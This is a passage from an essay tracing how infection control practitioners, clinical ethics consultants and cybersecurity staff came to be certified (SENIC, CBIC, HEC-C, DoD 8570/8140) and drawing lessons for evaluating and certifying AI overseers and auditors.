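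The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) filled some of the gap. From 1965 it developed infection control methods in eight community hospitals, and by the end of the decade Claire Coppage was running its course for nurses. Many early programmes relied on someone who had spent a week at the CDC, or had learned from someone who had. They had much the same knowledge and attitudes, but few had ever investigated an outbreak. When they found a problem, they often applied a published guideline instead of looking for the local cause. Dixon notes that the evidence behind many guidelines was weak.

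Some of the field's leaders entered it by accident. Dennis Maki planned to be a heart surgeon until the government drafted him during the Vietnam War and sent him to the CDC, as he recalls in *A journey through the past leads to a call for action* (2013). When his superiors assigned him to an outbreak of serratia, a kind of bacteria, he asked what serratia was. Nothing on his CV would have recommended him for infection control before 1970, when he helped investigate a national outbreak of bloodstream infections from contaminated intravenous fluids. He went on to write one of the first guidelines on preventing such infections.

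Hospitals choosing between a nurse and a laboratory worker also had little evidence to guide them. Emori, Haley and colleagues (1982), in *Comparison of surveillance and control activities*, compared 107 infection control nurses with 13 laboratory workers in the same job. The laboratory workers spent more time investigating outbreaks and seemed better at it. The nurses taught more, spent more time where ward staff could see them, and seemed less hesitant to speak up when a colleague didn't wash properly. The sample of laboratory workers was small, but a board that picks an AI overseer for technical skill alone could similarly get someone who investigates well but hesitates to challenge colleagues.

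Coppage recruited two people from each class to help plan a professional association. In 1972 the planners met for three days in Raleigh, North Carolina, and founded APIC, as Goldrick recounts. Its first president, Pat Lynch, had taken the CDC course in 1969. In 1976 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began to require an infection control programme, but the people who ran these programmes still had no certificate to earn.

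### The SENIC study

Robert Haley, who came to the CDC in the early 1970s, remembers infection control as controversial. People in the field feared that hospitals would cut their programmes unless someone could show that the programmes worked. So the CDC began the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control, or SENIC ("nosocomial" means acquired in hospital).

The researchers sorted hospitals by region, size and teaching status and drew 338 at random. Reviewers read more than 339,000 patient records, according to CDC's 1992 summary, *Public Health Focus*. They looked for infections of surgical wounds, the urinary tract, the lungs and the bloodstream. About half the records came from 1975–76, and the rest from 1970, when few hospitals had programmes.

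In 1976 the team also surveyed every American hospital about its programme. They recorded who did the work and used the answers to rate how actively each hospital looked for infections and how vigorously it tried to prevent them. They compared changes in infection rates between hospitals with strong and weak programmes, adjusting for other differences in hospitals and patients. Measuring each hospital against its own past removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as a modern building, but it can't rule out that a new director both started a programme and improved the hospital in other ways.

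Haley and colleagues (1985) found that the most effective programmes had these features:

- organised work on both counting infections and preventing them
- one infection control nurse for every 250 beds
- a doctor trained in infection control
- a system for telling surgeons how often their patients' wounds became infected

Programmes with all of these cut infections by an estimated 32%. In hospitals without an effective programme, the infection rate rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976. Better detection could explain part of that rise. UT Southwestern's list of SENIC papers includes one on how hospitals recognised more infections in those years by using more diagnostic tests.

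The 32% is also an indirect estimate. Only 0.2% of American hospitals had programmes that worked against all four kinds of infection, so a random sample of 338 would contain about one. Each kind of infection required a different mix of features, and the team presumably calculated the total from hospitals that did well against one or two kinds.

Programme heads had been more optimistic about prevention. *The "hospital epidemiologist" in U.S. hospitals, 1976-1977* (Haley, 1980) describes them as a very mixed group, 40% of them pathologists. On average they thought that about half of hospital infections were preventable. Those who had held the post longer gave lower estimates, which were probably more accurate if SENIC's figure of roughly a third is right.

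### Outcomes before certificates

Nobody in the study's hospitals held a certificate in infection control, because none existed when the team collected its data. SENIC supported having enough nurses, a trained doctor and regular feedback to surgeons, but it listed no particular qualification for the nurse. It also gave hospital managers a financial argument. By one estimate, a programme cost $60,000 per 250 beds in 1985 dollars and paid for itself if it prevented about 6% of infections.

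The Joint Commission began requiring programmes in 1976, when the SENIC researchers were still gathering data, and the main results came out in 1985. These dates don't fit Dixon's account, which credits SENIC with persuading the commission to impose the requirement. Haley's account is more plausible. He recalls that the commission later changed its recommendations to include the features SENIC had identified.

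A second survey in 1983 showed how hospitals had responded to the requirement and to the growth of the field. *Update from the SENIC project* (Haley, Morgan and colleagues, 1985) compared it with the first survey.

| | 1976 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an infection control nurse per 250 beds | 22% | 57% |
| Hospitals that tracked surgical wound infections | 90% | 79% |
| Hospitals that told surgeons their own infection rates | 19% | 13% |
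| Share of the nation's hospital infections prevented | 6% | 9% |

Only 15% of hospitals had a doctor trained in infection control. Hospitals had hired many more nurses but were less likely to give surgeons uncomfortable numbers, perhaps because an accreditor can check staffing more easily than whether a hospital is candid with its surgeons. An AI company could similarly hire a respected safety team but never show the team's findings to the people who decide on releases.

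The staffing ratio has probably lasted longer than its evidence justifies. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, a European project found some thirty years after SENIC that hospitals still had the same ratio, about four infection control nurses per 1,000 beds. Experts by then considered it outdated and wanted about one nurse per 100 beds in acute care.

### Writing the first examination

On 11 December 1981, APIC authorised its lawyer, Ralph Rivkind, to set up a certifying body, which became the Certification Board of Infection Control (CBIC). Its first 11 directors (nine nurses, a doctor and a laboratory technologist) had to design an examination that none of them had taken.

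Certification began with a survey of practitioners about their tasks and the knowledge these required. *A national task analysis of infection control practitioners* (Jackson, McArthur and colleagues, 1984) reports that 473 of 600 practitioners answered it in 1982. The typical practitioner was a nurse who had worked full time in infection control for two to ten years. She had received her last degree or diploma more than 15 years earlier, before most hospitals employed anyone in infection control, so it was little evidence of whether she could do the job.

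CBIC used the survey to help write the examination, which it first gave on 19 November 1983. A survey of this kind helps examiners base questions on real work, but it can't show which tasks prevent infections. SENIC could help show that, but its main results were still two years away.

Rivkind (2012) explains that a certifying body needs to be structurally and financially independent of the profession. CBIC has been only partly independent. It borrowed heavily from APIC in its early years and took a long time to repay the loans. APIC still nominates and approves CBIC's directors. CBIC can veto a nominee, but it can't change this arrangement without APIC's permission. Good tests are expensive, so a body that certifies AI auditors would probably have to raise its first money from the same small community whose members it examined. In CBIC's *Celebrating excellence* (2023), an early participant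 remembers two major challenges, paying for a rigorous test and convincing practitioners that they needed one.

### Today's examination

The current examination has 150 multiple-choice questions, 135 of which are scored, and candidates have three hours. They can take it at a test centre or at home under remote supervision. CBIC still bases the examination on surveys of practitioners, which it repeats every five to seven years.

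In its handbook, CBIC (2026) says that candidates should have some post-secondary education in a health-related field, direct responsibility for infection prevention, and at least a year of full-time experience or the equivalent. But it doesn't ask them for documents, and in Infection Control Today's *Clarifying Eligibility for the CIC Examination*, its executive director stresses that these guidelines are not requirements. CBIC also states in the handbook that it does not vet anyone's education or experience, or assess whether a candidate can do "anything other than pass the exam", so employers have to check the rest themselves.

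The certificate lasts five years. Holders can renew it by passing the examination again or by collecting 40 credits, most of them earned by an hour of teaching or training each. Until 2026, CBIC also let them renew by taking an unsupervised, open-book test, according to Al Mohajer in *CBIC Updates*. The credits amount to about eight hours of teaching or training a year, which may be enough in infection control but probably not in AI auditing.

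Al Mohajer, CBIC's president-elect, counts 11,423 certificate holders worldwide, about 80% of them in the United States. In a 2020 survey cited in *Bridging the Gap* (Holmes, McCarty and colleagues, 2024), fewer than half of practitioners were certified or planned to be, and fewer than three-quarters of candidates pass on their first attempt.

CBIC aims this examination at people already in the job, so a hospital usually can't use it to choose among beginners. CBIC has offered an entry-level examination since 2020, but only 782 people hold that certificate. In 2025 it introduced a leadership credential, which 178 people hold. That credential is closer to a track record than the examinations are, because it is based on a portfolio of past work with measurable effects.

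### Do certified staff prevent more infections?

For *Certification in infection control matters*, Pogorzelska, Stone and Larson (2012) surveyed the infection control departments of about 200 California hospitals. Hospitals with a certified infection control director had significantly fewer bloodstream infections with MRSA, a staphylococcus that resists many antibiotics. Pogorzelska told HealthLeaders that the rate was about 78% lower.

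That is too large to be mainly the effect of a certificate. SENIC attributed a 32% reduction to a complete programme, including nurses, a trained doctor and feedback. Dixon describes two projects from 2005–06 in which intensive-care staff adopted simple measures aimed directly at infections from catheters in large veins, and these infections fell by about 65%. A director's examination result affects patients much less directly than either of these. MRSA bloodstream infections are also uncommon in any one hospital, so rates can vary a lot by chance.

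As with board-certified doctors, better hospitals may simply be more likely to hire certified staff. Well-run hospitals are more likely to pay for study time and examination fees, and ambitious staff may prefer to work there. Suppose 100 well-run hospitals have 2 infections per 10,000 patient-days and 100 badly run ones have 4. If 70 of the well-run hospitals and 30 of the others employ a certified director, hospitals with certified directors will average 2.6 infections, 24% fewer than the 3.4 at the rest, even if certification has no effect.

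*Use of Central Venous Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infection Prevention Practices by US Hospitals* (Krein, Hofer and colleagues, 2007) looked at practices instead of infections. The researchers surveyed 719 hospitals in 2005, and 516 replied. Hospitals with a certified infection control professional were more likely to follow recommended practices for preventing catheter infections. This link is easier to believe, because the person who runs infection control can directly influence how doctors insert a catheter. But infection control coordinators reported their own hospitals' practices, and certified coordinators may have known better which answer was right. The type of hospital mattered too, with full sterile precautions standard at 84% of hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs and 71% of others.

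Later work hasn't settled the question. In *Impact of certified infection preventionists in acute care settings*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reviewed the studies of certified staff. In Al Mohajer's account of certification's value to the public, the specific findings are again about practices, such as careful use of antibiotics and letting nurses decide when to remove a urinary catheter.

Much of this research also comes from people with a stake in the certificate. Marx, Callery and Boukidjian declared ties to CBIC in *Value of certification in infection prevention and control* (2019). Elaine Larson, a co-author of the California study, held the certificate and edited the journal that published the study, which began as APIC's own journal. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but an outside team should repeat the studies.

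CBIC could make a better study possible by giving independent researchers the scores of directors who barely passed and barely failed, who are probably similar in skill and work in similar hospitals. If infections then fell more where the director had passed, the certificate itself would be making a difference, perhaps by giving the director more authority. To learn whether the examination measures useful knowledge, the researchers would have to compare high scorers with low scorers, but any difference in infections might again arise because high scorers work in better hospitals.

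### What AI overseers could count

SENIC was possible because hospital infections were common, about two million a year, and reviewers could identify them from patient records. Comparing hospitals fairly takes more than counting infections. Gaynes, Richards and colleagues (2001), in *Feeding back surveillance data to prevent hospital-acquired infections*, attribute the success of the CDC's reporting system partly to standard definitions and to rates adjusted for patients' risk. A hospital that performs many transplants will have more infections than one that mostly sets broken bones, even if its staff are better. Likewise, an AI model popular with security researchers will receive more requests about hacking than one made for schools.

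Some parts of AI oversight have a comparable measure, or could soon have one.

| Part of the work | What someone could count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking misuse | Share of a standard set of attacks that succeed | Developers may train against the set |
| Catching everyday errors | Harmful answers per million conversations | Companies define harm differently |
| Auditing | Planted faults found, and claims that fail a recheck | Requires the company's cooperation |
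| Preventing catastrophe | Nothing that has happened yet | Near misses may not predict disasters |

The effect of oversight is hardest to measure when the events it prevents are rare, even if they fall well short of catastrophe. If a hospital has 500 infections a year, a 32% reduction is a fall of 160, and chance rarely moves such a count by more than about 45. If a typical AI company has one serious incident a year and good oversight also prevents 32% of them, researchers would need about 130 company-years of data with good oversight and 130 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The six companies that signed the White House accord would take more than 40 years to supply that much data.

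Thousands of hospitals, banks and public agencies use AI, so a study modelled on SENIC could compare error rates in those with and without a trained AI overseer. Researchers would learn little about who should oversee a frontier developer, but they could learn which staffing and training help with ordinary failures.

Any such study would have to allow for people finding more when they look harder. Before their main analysis, the SENIC researchers ran a separate study in one hospital to find out whether starting a programme changed what reviewers could find in patient records (*Effect of an infection surveillance and control program on the accuracy*, 1980). Similarly, an AI company with a good monitoring team may report more incidents than a careless rival.

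Gaynes and colleagues listed voluntary participation and confidentiality among the reasons the CDC's system worked. Since then, many states have made hospitals publish their infection rates, and in 2008 Congress told Medicare, the federal insurance programme, to stop paying hospitals extra for treating certain infections. Both changes give hospitals a reason to prevent infections, but also to overlook them. AI companies would have the same incentives if they had to publish their rates of harmful answers, so an outside team would need to recount those answers in a random sample of conversations, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

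## How clinical ethics consultants came to be certified

American hospitals appointed thousands of clinical ethics consultants before anyone had agreed on what qualified them, as had happened with infection control. Hospitals could at least check whether infection control worked by counting infections, but clinical ethics has no outcome that is as easy to count.

A clinical ethics consultant helps patients, families and hospital staff who disagree or are unsure about what would be right. Suppose a stroke has left a man of 80 unconscious and on a ventilator. His daughter says he would hate to live like this, his son wants every possible treatment, and the doctor in charge thinks more treatment is pointless. A nurse asks for a consultation. The consultant reads the man's records, looks for a document in which he named someone to decide for him, and talks separately to the doctor, the nurses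 and both children. She then brings them together, explains what the law and hospital policy allow, and asks what the man himself would want. She may recommend a course of action but usually can't order one.

### Committees before qualifications

The role of clinical ethics consultant grew partly out of the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, who was 21 when she lost consciousness in 1975. Her parents asked her doctors to disconnect her ventilator. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the doctors could do so without legal liability if a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of regaining awareness. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of how hospitals employ and pay ethicists, describes the ruling as an instruction to hospitals to set up committees that could resolve hard cases before they reached a court.

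The committee in the Quinlan case only had to confirm a medical prognosis, which doctors are trained to make. Later committees took on disputes about values, for which no profession had recognised training.

In 1992 the Joint Commission, which already required hospitals to run infection control programmes, began to require a "mechanism" for dealing with ethical conflicts in patient care. Under the current wording, hospitals must have a process that lets staff, patients and families address ethical issues. Larger hospitals typically meet this with a consultation service, but the commission doesn't require one.

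### Three cases a year

Ellen Fox, Sarah Myers and Robert Pearlman surveyed American general hospitals in 1999–2000 and published the results in 2007. Fox, Danis and colleagues repeated the survey in 2017–18 and reported the results in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2022). Both times, the researchers questioned the person most involved in ethics at each hospital in a random sample of 600.

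| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86% |
| Cases handled in the past year by the median service | 3 | 3 |
| Cases handled nationally in a year (estimate) | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| People who handled them (estimate) | 29,000 | 27,000 |
| Consultants with a bioethics fellowship or graduate degree | 5% | 8% |
| Consultants who learned under an experienced colleague's direct supervision | 41% | 40% |
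| Consultants who learned without such supervision | 45% | 41% |
| Hospitals that formally evaluated their service | 28% | 19% |

(The rise from 5% to 8% could be due to chance.)

Nearly half of the consultants in 2018 were doctors or nurses, and most of the rest were social workers, chaplains, administrators and other health workers. Only 2% were described as ethicists. Consultants at a service with three cases a year, typically shared among several people, get very little of the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary.

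The first survey alarmed people in the field. Low-quality consultation might harm patients (Fox 2016, *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation*), and the services had little oversight. The bioethicist Howard Brody said that if ethics committees were a drug, "they would not be approved", according to Bioethics Today's *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation*.

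Professional groups responded with practice standards, study guides, a code of ethics and evaluation tools. But by 2018 consultants were hardly better trained, and fewer hospitals evaluated their work. Fox and colleagues suspect that the reforms mostly reached large teaching hospitals, where the reformers tended to work. Among hospitals with a consultation service, those with at least 500 beds averaged about 75 cases a year, while those with fewer than 100 averaged 1.7. About 71% of respondents at the small hospitals thought their service had enough money, compared with 32% at the largest, perhaps because people who rarely do consultations don't notice what they lack.

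Consultants gave these answers about their own services, mostly from memory. The second survey ended in September 2018, two months before the first national examination, so it can't show whether the examination helped.

### Competencies and portfolios

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the field's main professional society, published *Core Competencies for Health Care Ethics Consultation* in 1998. The report set out the knowledge and skills a consultant should have, and the 2011 edition added standards for the consultation itself. Hospitals did not have to follow either edition.

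A few practising consultants then tried to measure their own work. In *The clinical ethics credentialing project* (2010), they describe monthly meetings where they applied a standard scoring tool to their case notes. They met resistance and disagreement, even though everyone had volunteered.

In 2013 an ASBH task force proposed a formal assessment. Kodish, Fins and colleagues, in *Quality Attestation for Clinical Ethics Consultants*, wrote that the field had failed for decades to agree on whether consultants should be accountable at all. Their assessment had two steps:

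1. The candidate submits a portfolio with a CV, a summary of relevant training, a statement of her approach to clinical ethics, letters of evaluation and discussions of cases.
2. If the portfolio passes, examiners question her in person, partly about those cases.

The task force wanted evidence that a candidate could work independently in many clinical settings, according to The Hastings Center's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2013). In a pilot, reviewers scored 23 portfolios. The scores varied widely, so the reviewers could at least tell some candidates apart.

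Two reviewers may not give the same portfolio the same score. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, had developed a tool for judging a consultation from its written record. Magnus reports in *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation* that raters who used the tool's four-point scale agreed only 43% of the time. When they only had to choose between pass and fail, they agreed 74% of the time. Two raters choosing at random, with each score equally likely, would agree 25% of the time on the four-point scale and 50% of the time on pass or fail.

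On the same assumptions as for the safety researchers who judged research proposals, 74% agreement means each rater is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 94% of the time. So a certifying body could probably get usable verdicts from three raters, as long as it didn't ask them to make fine distinctions. The department also found that better-trained raters agreed more, whereas ASBH had trained its pilot reviewers inconsistently.

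Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, thought the task force had perhaps been wrong to announce who passed. The oral examination could have been used to check the portfolio scores only if people with low scores took it too, and someone who has just failed is unlikely to volunteer. A pilot assessment of AI auditors could avoid this problem by putting every candidate through every stage before releasing any results.

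### The written examination

ASBH next created and funded a certification commission, which chose a multiple-choice examination instead. Bruce, Feudtner and colleagues report in *Developing, Administering, and Scoring the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Examination* that 138 people took the exam when it was first held, in November 2018. Those who pass can put HEC-C, for "Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified", after their names.

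Candidates need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of experience. A supervisor or colleague must be available to confirm the experience, and the commission audits 10% of applications at random. Antommaria, Feudtner and colleagues explain these choices on the commission's behalf in *The Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* (2020). They found little evidence on whether a consultant's degrees or number of cases affect the quality of her work, so they relied on a survey of the workforce. Most respondents had a bachelor's degree but no higher one, and 58% handled ten or fewer formal consultations a year.

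The entry requirements therefore describe the people who already did the job, whether or not they did it well. An ethicist writing for Baylor College of Medicine objects that the average consultant's 100 hours of ethics work a year doesn't explain why 400 hours should be the minimum. The commission also didn't define a consultation or require a minimum number of consultations, so two candidates with 400 hours each may have seen very different numbers of patients.

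Early on, the commission had received 225 applications and certified 209 people, according to Relias Media's *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults*. At most 16 applicants could have failed and stayed uncertified, so the examination was screening out very few of the people who applied. These figures don't give a pass rate, because some applicants may not have sat the examination and others may have passed on a second attempt. The applicants may also have been unusually good, since consultants who volunteer for a new examination are probably more confident than those who don't.

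Most consultants have not become certified. Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023) reports 779 certified consultants by June 2023, about 3% of the estimated 27,000 who do the work. Some hospitals had begun to write "HEC-C preferred" in job advertisements. In a survey of 134 certified consultants, about half said their employer had paid at least part of the fees, but only 10% had received a raise or a promotion.

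Employers can also confuse the certificate with others. Bioethics Today's *One Letter Apart* describes similar-looking credentials, including one from an organisation called AIHCP. ASBH has registered its titles as trademarks, but no licensing board decides who may call themselves a certified ethics consultant. The title "certified AI auditor" could easily cause the same confusion.

### What each kind of test reveals

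| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | How the candidate handled real cases and explained her reasons | Cases she left out, and anything her notes don't record |
| Interview or oral examination | How she defends a decision and responds to new facts | Whether she acts as she talks; examiners may also favour fluent candidates |
| Multiple-choice test | Knowledge of law, policy, concepts and accepted procedure | How she treats a grieving family or an angry surgeon |
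| Simulated consultation | What she does in the room | How she behaves when the stakes are real |

The commission considered richer tests but decided against them. Antommaria and colleagues argue that multiple choice gives every candidate comparable questions, produces reproducible marks, and costs less than exams that candidates must travel to. They say that agreement between raters is inconsistent on existing scales for scoring simulations. These are good reasons for choosing a format that is fair to candidates, but a hospital might still prefer a less precise test if it measured the ability the hospital needs and multiple choice did not.

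Asking raters simpler questions can make the scoring of simulations more consistent. Raters using Loyola University Chicago's *Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) Scoring Rubric* watch a consultation and mark each item as done, not done or done incorrectly. One item is whether the consultant says who she is and explains her role. Raters should easily agree on that, but a consultant could do everything on such a list and still handle the family badly.

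Portfolios would be more informative if candidates didn't choose their own cases. A candidate who handled 20 cases and did well in six can submit only those six. Assessors could instead draw cases at random from the hospital's log. The same method would work for AI auditors if clients let assessors read confidential reports. A consultant in a small hospital who handles three cases a year would still need four years to collect a dozen.

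The people who run the certificate make modest claims for it. Antommaria and colleagues write that certification doesn't assure expertise in any profession, and that hospitals still need interviews, references and supervision. ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, a page aimed at candidates, says the credential affirms "basic competence". It also says that holders demonstrate an ability to analyse ethical questions and resolve conflicts, which is harder to support with a multiple-choice test. Claire Horner, who led an assessment of the programme's first year, doesn't think the examination yet measures the ability to do a good consultation, according to *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* (2020).

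### Can anyone certify moral expertise?

Some critics doubt that an ethics exam can have an answer key. The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt argued that modern societies have many moralities and no neutral way to choose among them. In his view, hospital consultants mostly give legal advice, manage risk and mediate, whatever they call it. Peter Singer had defended moral expertise in 1972, arguing that someone who understands moral concepts, knows the common errors in moral argument and has time to gather the facts is more likely than other people to reach a sound conclusion.

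Singer is probably right that training helps people avoid bad arguments. But two trained people can reason carefully and still disagree about the man on the ventilator, because one puts more weight on preserving life and the other on sparing him a life he would have hated. Unlike with a forecast, nobody can settle the disagreement by waiting a year to see who was right.

Craig Klugman, a bioethicist who has worked with ethics services at six hospitals, tried the 15 sample questions and got 13 "correct". In *Credentialing Exam is A Battle for Power and Soul of Bioethics*, he writes that he got one wrong because he did not recognise the acronym STADA, which begins "Sit down, tell me about Mama". He could trace it to only one training programme, in the New York area. Other questions were about what a consultant should do first, although hospitals take the steps in different orders. He concluded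 that the examination would decide whose school of thought counted as right, which is much what Wilensky and Abbott might have predicted for a new profession.

The commission's chair, Felicia Cohn, told Relias Media that the content came from a national study of consultants' work, not from any one institution's programme. Her reply addresses the choice of topics better than it addresses the wording of particular questions. The commission checks for bad questions by looking for ones that otherwise strong candidates get wrong. That would not catch a question like the one about STADA if many of the strong candidates had trained in the same place. A better check would compare candidates who have similar total scores but trained at different schools. If only one school's graduates do well on a question, the examiners should probably drop it.

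The examination is voluntary, and about 97% of consultants work without it, so Klugman overstates his objection when he writes that it determines who can practise.

Defenders of certification can also reply that it needn't test whether a consultant's moral views are true. A consultant has to know who may legally decide for an unconscious patient, what hospital policy permits, and how to run a tense meeting without taking sides. The Hastings Center quotes the 2013 task force's warning that consultants need training to avoid "imposing their values and judgments". An examiner with no opinion about when life is worth prolonging could still fail someone who ignored a patient's written wishes.

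The surveys suggest that services are weak on process. In 2018, only 70% of active services told Fox and colleagues that they often or always talked one-on-one with the patient or family, down from 78% in 2000. Only a quarter required anyone to notify the patient or the patient's representative before a consultation. But consultants do more than manage a process. On average, services recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases. Some of those recommendations presumably applied the law or the patient's known wishes, but others must have involved a moral judgement that no certificate covers.

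Even standards of process depend partly on the institution. In Health Care Ethics USA, a Catholic ethicist replied to the 2013 proposal that the many ethicists in Catholic health care would need a more specific portfolio and oral examination. Catholic hospitals follow the Church's teaching on questions such as sterilisation, so advice that is right there could be a mistake elsewhere.

### What the Schneiderman trial tested

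The best-known evidence that consultation helps is older than the certificate. In 2003 Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published a randomised trial run in the intensive care units of seven American hospitals. It covered 551 patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values, or was about to. Staff offered an ethics consultation in about half of the cases, and the other patients received the usual care.

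About the same number of patients died in each group. Among those who died in hospital, patients in the consultation group had spent an average of 8.7 days there, compared with 11.6 in the other group, according to Nanavaty's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*. They had spent 6.5 days on a ventilator, compared with 8.2. Staff and family decision-makers were satisfied with the consultations and did not feel the consultant had pushed them into a decision.

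The researchers thought the extra days of treatment had probably done the patients no good. Most doctors would agree, but the son in the earlier example might not, since he would value three more days of his father's life. The researchers had to make a moral judgement before they could count fewer days as a success. Doctors also can't be sure in advance who will die, so some of this treatment looked useless only in hindsight.

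The trial tested whether offering a consultation made a difference. It didn't compare trained consultants with untrained ones, and no national certificate existed at the time. A later study in Taiwan, *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, describes its consultants' qualifications in more detail. All had doctoral degrees, more than ten years of clinical training and over 20 hours of education in clinical ethics, so the study couldn't compare trained consultants with untrained ones either.

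A large hospital could test whether the certificate matters by assigning each new case at random to a certified or an uncertified consultant. Trained raters could judge the records without knowing who had written them, and interviewers could ask families whether they had understood their choices. The largest services handle enough cases to do this within a few years, especially if several pooled their results.

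### Values in AI oversight

AI overseers face disputes about values too, though theirs are usually mixed with disputes about facts. Suppose a new model would speed up the work of thousands of biologists but might also help a few people make a weapon. An auditor can test how much the model helps a novice do this, and other auditors can check her result, but no test can show how much extra risk is worth accepting for faster medical research.

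An examination for AI overseers could cover the first kind of question and ask candidates to recognise the second. If a company says a risk is "acceptably low", a good candidate would ask how large the company thinks the risk is, how it was measured, who would bear it, and who decided it was acceptable. Examiners who disagree about AI risk could still agree that those questions need answers, but they would find it much harder to agree on how to mark a candidate's own view of whether to release a model.

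The comparison with hospitals is less helpful once the overseer has to decide. A clinical ethics consultant can often rely on what the patient wanted, and the law usually identifies someone who can speak for him. A powerful AI model could harm millions of people, who want different things and have no representative they all chose. A consultant can also leave the final decision to the family and the doctors, but a director who votes on a release has to act on some view of how much risk is acceptable. Whoever appoints her should therefore ask what that view is and be ready to defend choosing someone who holds it.

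## How cybersecurity came to rely on certificates and practical tests

The commission that certifies ethics consultants chose a multiple-choice exam partly because raters disagree when they score simulated consultations. Cybersecurity skills are easier to test, because examiners can set up a network with known weaknesses and see whether a candidate breaks in. But the best-known cybersecurity certificates still rely on multiple-choice questions. The US Defense Department made such certificates compulsory for its security staff in 2005 and has since made them one option among several.

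### What the credentials test

In 1978, the association now called ISACA introduced the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) certificate for people who check an organisation's computer systems and the controls around them. The nonprofit ISC2 followed in 1994 with the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), which covers the whole field, including encryption and physical security. A later certificate, the OSCP from the company OffSec, is for people who break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

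Firms have credentials too. CREST, a nonprofit founded in Britain in 2006, accredits companies that test their clients' defences and also examines individuals. That same year, the payment-card companies set up a council that approves firms to check whether shops protect card data. A shop usually chooses and pays its own assessor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there.

| Credential | What the candidate has to do |
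|---|---|
| CISA | Pass a multiple-choice examination and show five years' relevant work, part of which study can replace |
| CISSP | The same, and normally find a certificate holder who will vouch for her |
| OSCP | Break into several prepared machines in just under 24 hours, then write a report on how she did it |
| CREST accreditation (firms) | Show sound testing methods, safe handling of clients' data and qualified staff |
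| Payment-card assessor (firms) | Meet business requirements and employ assessors who have passed the council's training |

Requiring five years' work excludes beginners, but it doesn't show whether applicants did that work well. The OSCP exam is much closer to the job, and examiners can mark it reliably because candidates who break into a machine can prove it by copying a hidden file. But candidates know that the examiners left a way in. A real client's system may have no weakness that a tester can find, and the tester then has to decide when to stop looking and how much reassurance to give.

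Practical examinations can also leak. In 2020, notes on CREST's examinations appeared on a public website. An examiner who tests people by planting faults in AI safety reports would need to keep inventing new ones.

Certifying bodies mostly decided for themselves what to test. NIST (2022), the American standards agency, found that many certificates were older than the federal framework that describes cybersecurity jobs, so their designers had no standard for which knowledge and skills to cover.

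### The Pentagon's certificate rule

The Department of Defense's *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program* (2005) required everyone who did security work on the department's systems to hold one of 13 approved certificates, including CISA and CISSP. The rule applied regardless of job title, so it could cover a mechanic or an infantry soldier who looked after a few computers part-time. New civilian employees had to accept certification as a "condition of employment," a phrase also used in a union agreement at the Defense Logistics Agency. They had six months to pass. If they failed, they lost their special access, and the department had to supervise them or give them other work unless an official granted a waiver.

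When the list came out, some of the certifying bodies didn't yet have the accreditation the rule required and had only promised to get it within two years. The department had made their exams compulsory, which guaranteed them customers, before outsiders had finished checking the bodies that ran them.

The Department of Defense's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023) replaced the rule with one based on specific jobs.

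| | 2005 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of knowledge | An approved certificate | A degree, a training course or a certificate; for some existing staff, experience |
| Proof of practical skill | On-the-job evaluation for technical staff | On-the-job qualification for every role |
| Deadline for new staff | 6 months | 9 months for knowledge, 12 for practical skill |
| Match between certificate and job | "Strong correlation" | At least 70% of the job's core tasks and knowledge |

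The 2023 rule is more lenient with outside contractors, who must prove their knowledge before they start work but need the on-the-job qualification only if their contract says so. When the department explained the change in *DoD 8570 Information Assurance (IA) Program Transition to DoD 8140 CWQP* (2024), contractors were still under the old rule because nobody had updated the purchasing regulations. An AI regulator that relied on outside auditors could easily do the same, testing its own staff more strictly than the people who do most of the audits.

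Officials now describe the old approach as too crude. In GovCIO Media's *DOW Shifts Cyber Workforce Strategy Toward Skills-Based Model*, a Navy official says a "one-size-fits-all" certificate was no longer enough to ensure staff were ready. Mark Gorak, a senior official in the department's technology office, said he was "much more concerned about people who can actually do the job" than about their pedigree. Flexibility can also lower the standard for qualifying. A memo by Gorak (2025) lists an introductory course, Cyber 101, as one way to qualify, alongside a certificate or another approved course.

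The department has also begun to test applicants before it hires them. *Modernizing DoW Hiring* (Isnor, 2026) describes tests in which applicants for two kinds of network defense job work hands-on in a simulated network. The department has more than 7,600 unfilled cyber jobs and wants to use such tests for 10% of its openings by the end of the 2027 fiscal year. Isnor calls the tests "rigorously validated", but according to his timetable the department was still piloting and validating them in early 2026, and he gives no figures on whether people with high scores did better work.

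For firms, though, the department has recently moved away from certification. It had planned to begin the second phase of a cybersecurity certification programme for its contractors in November 2026. In July, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended that phase and kept only the contractors' self-assessments. It wanted to buy equipment faster and make it easier for small companies to compete. Certification does slow purchasing and make it harder for small companies to compete, but a company that assesses itself has an obvious reason to rate itself generously.

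### Why a 2013 committee advised against haste

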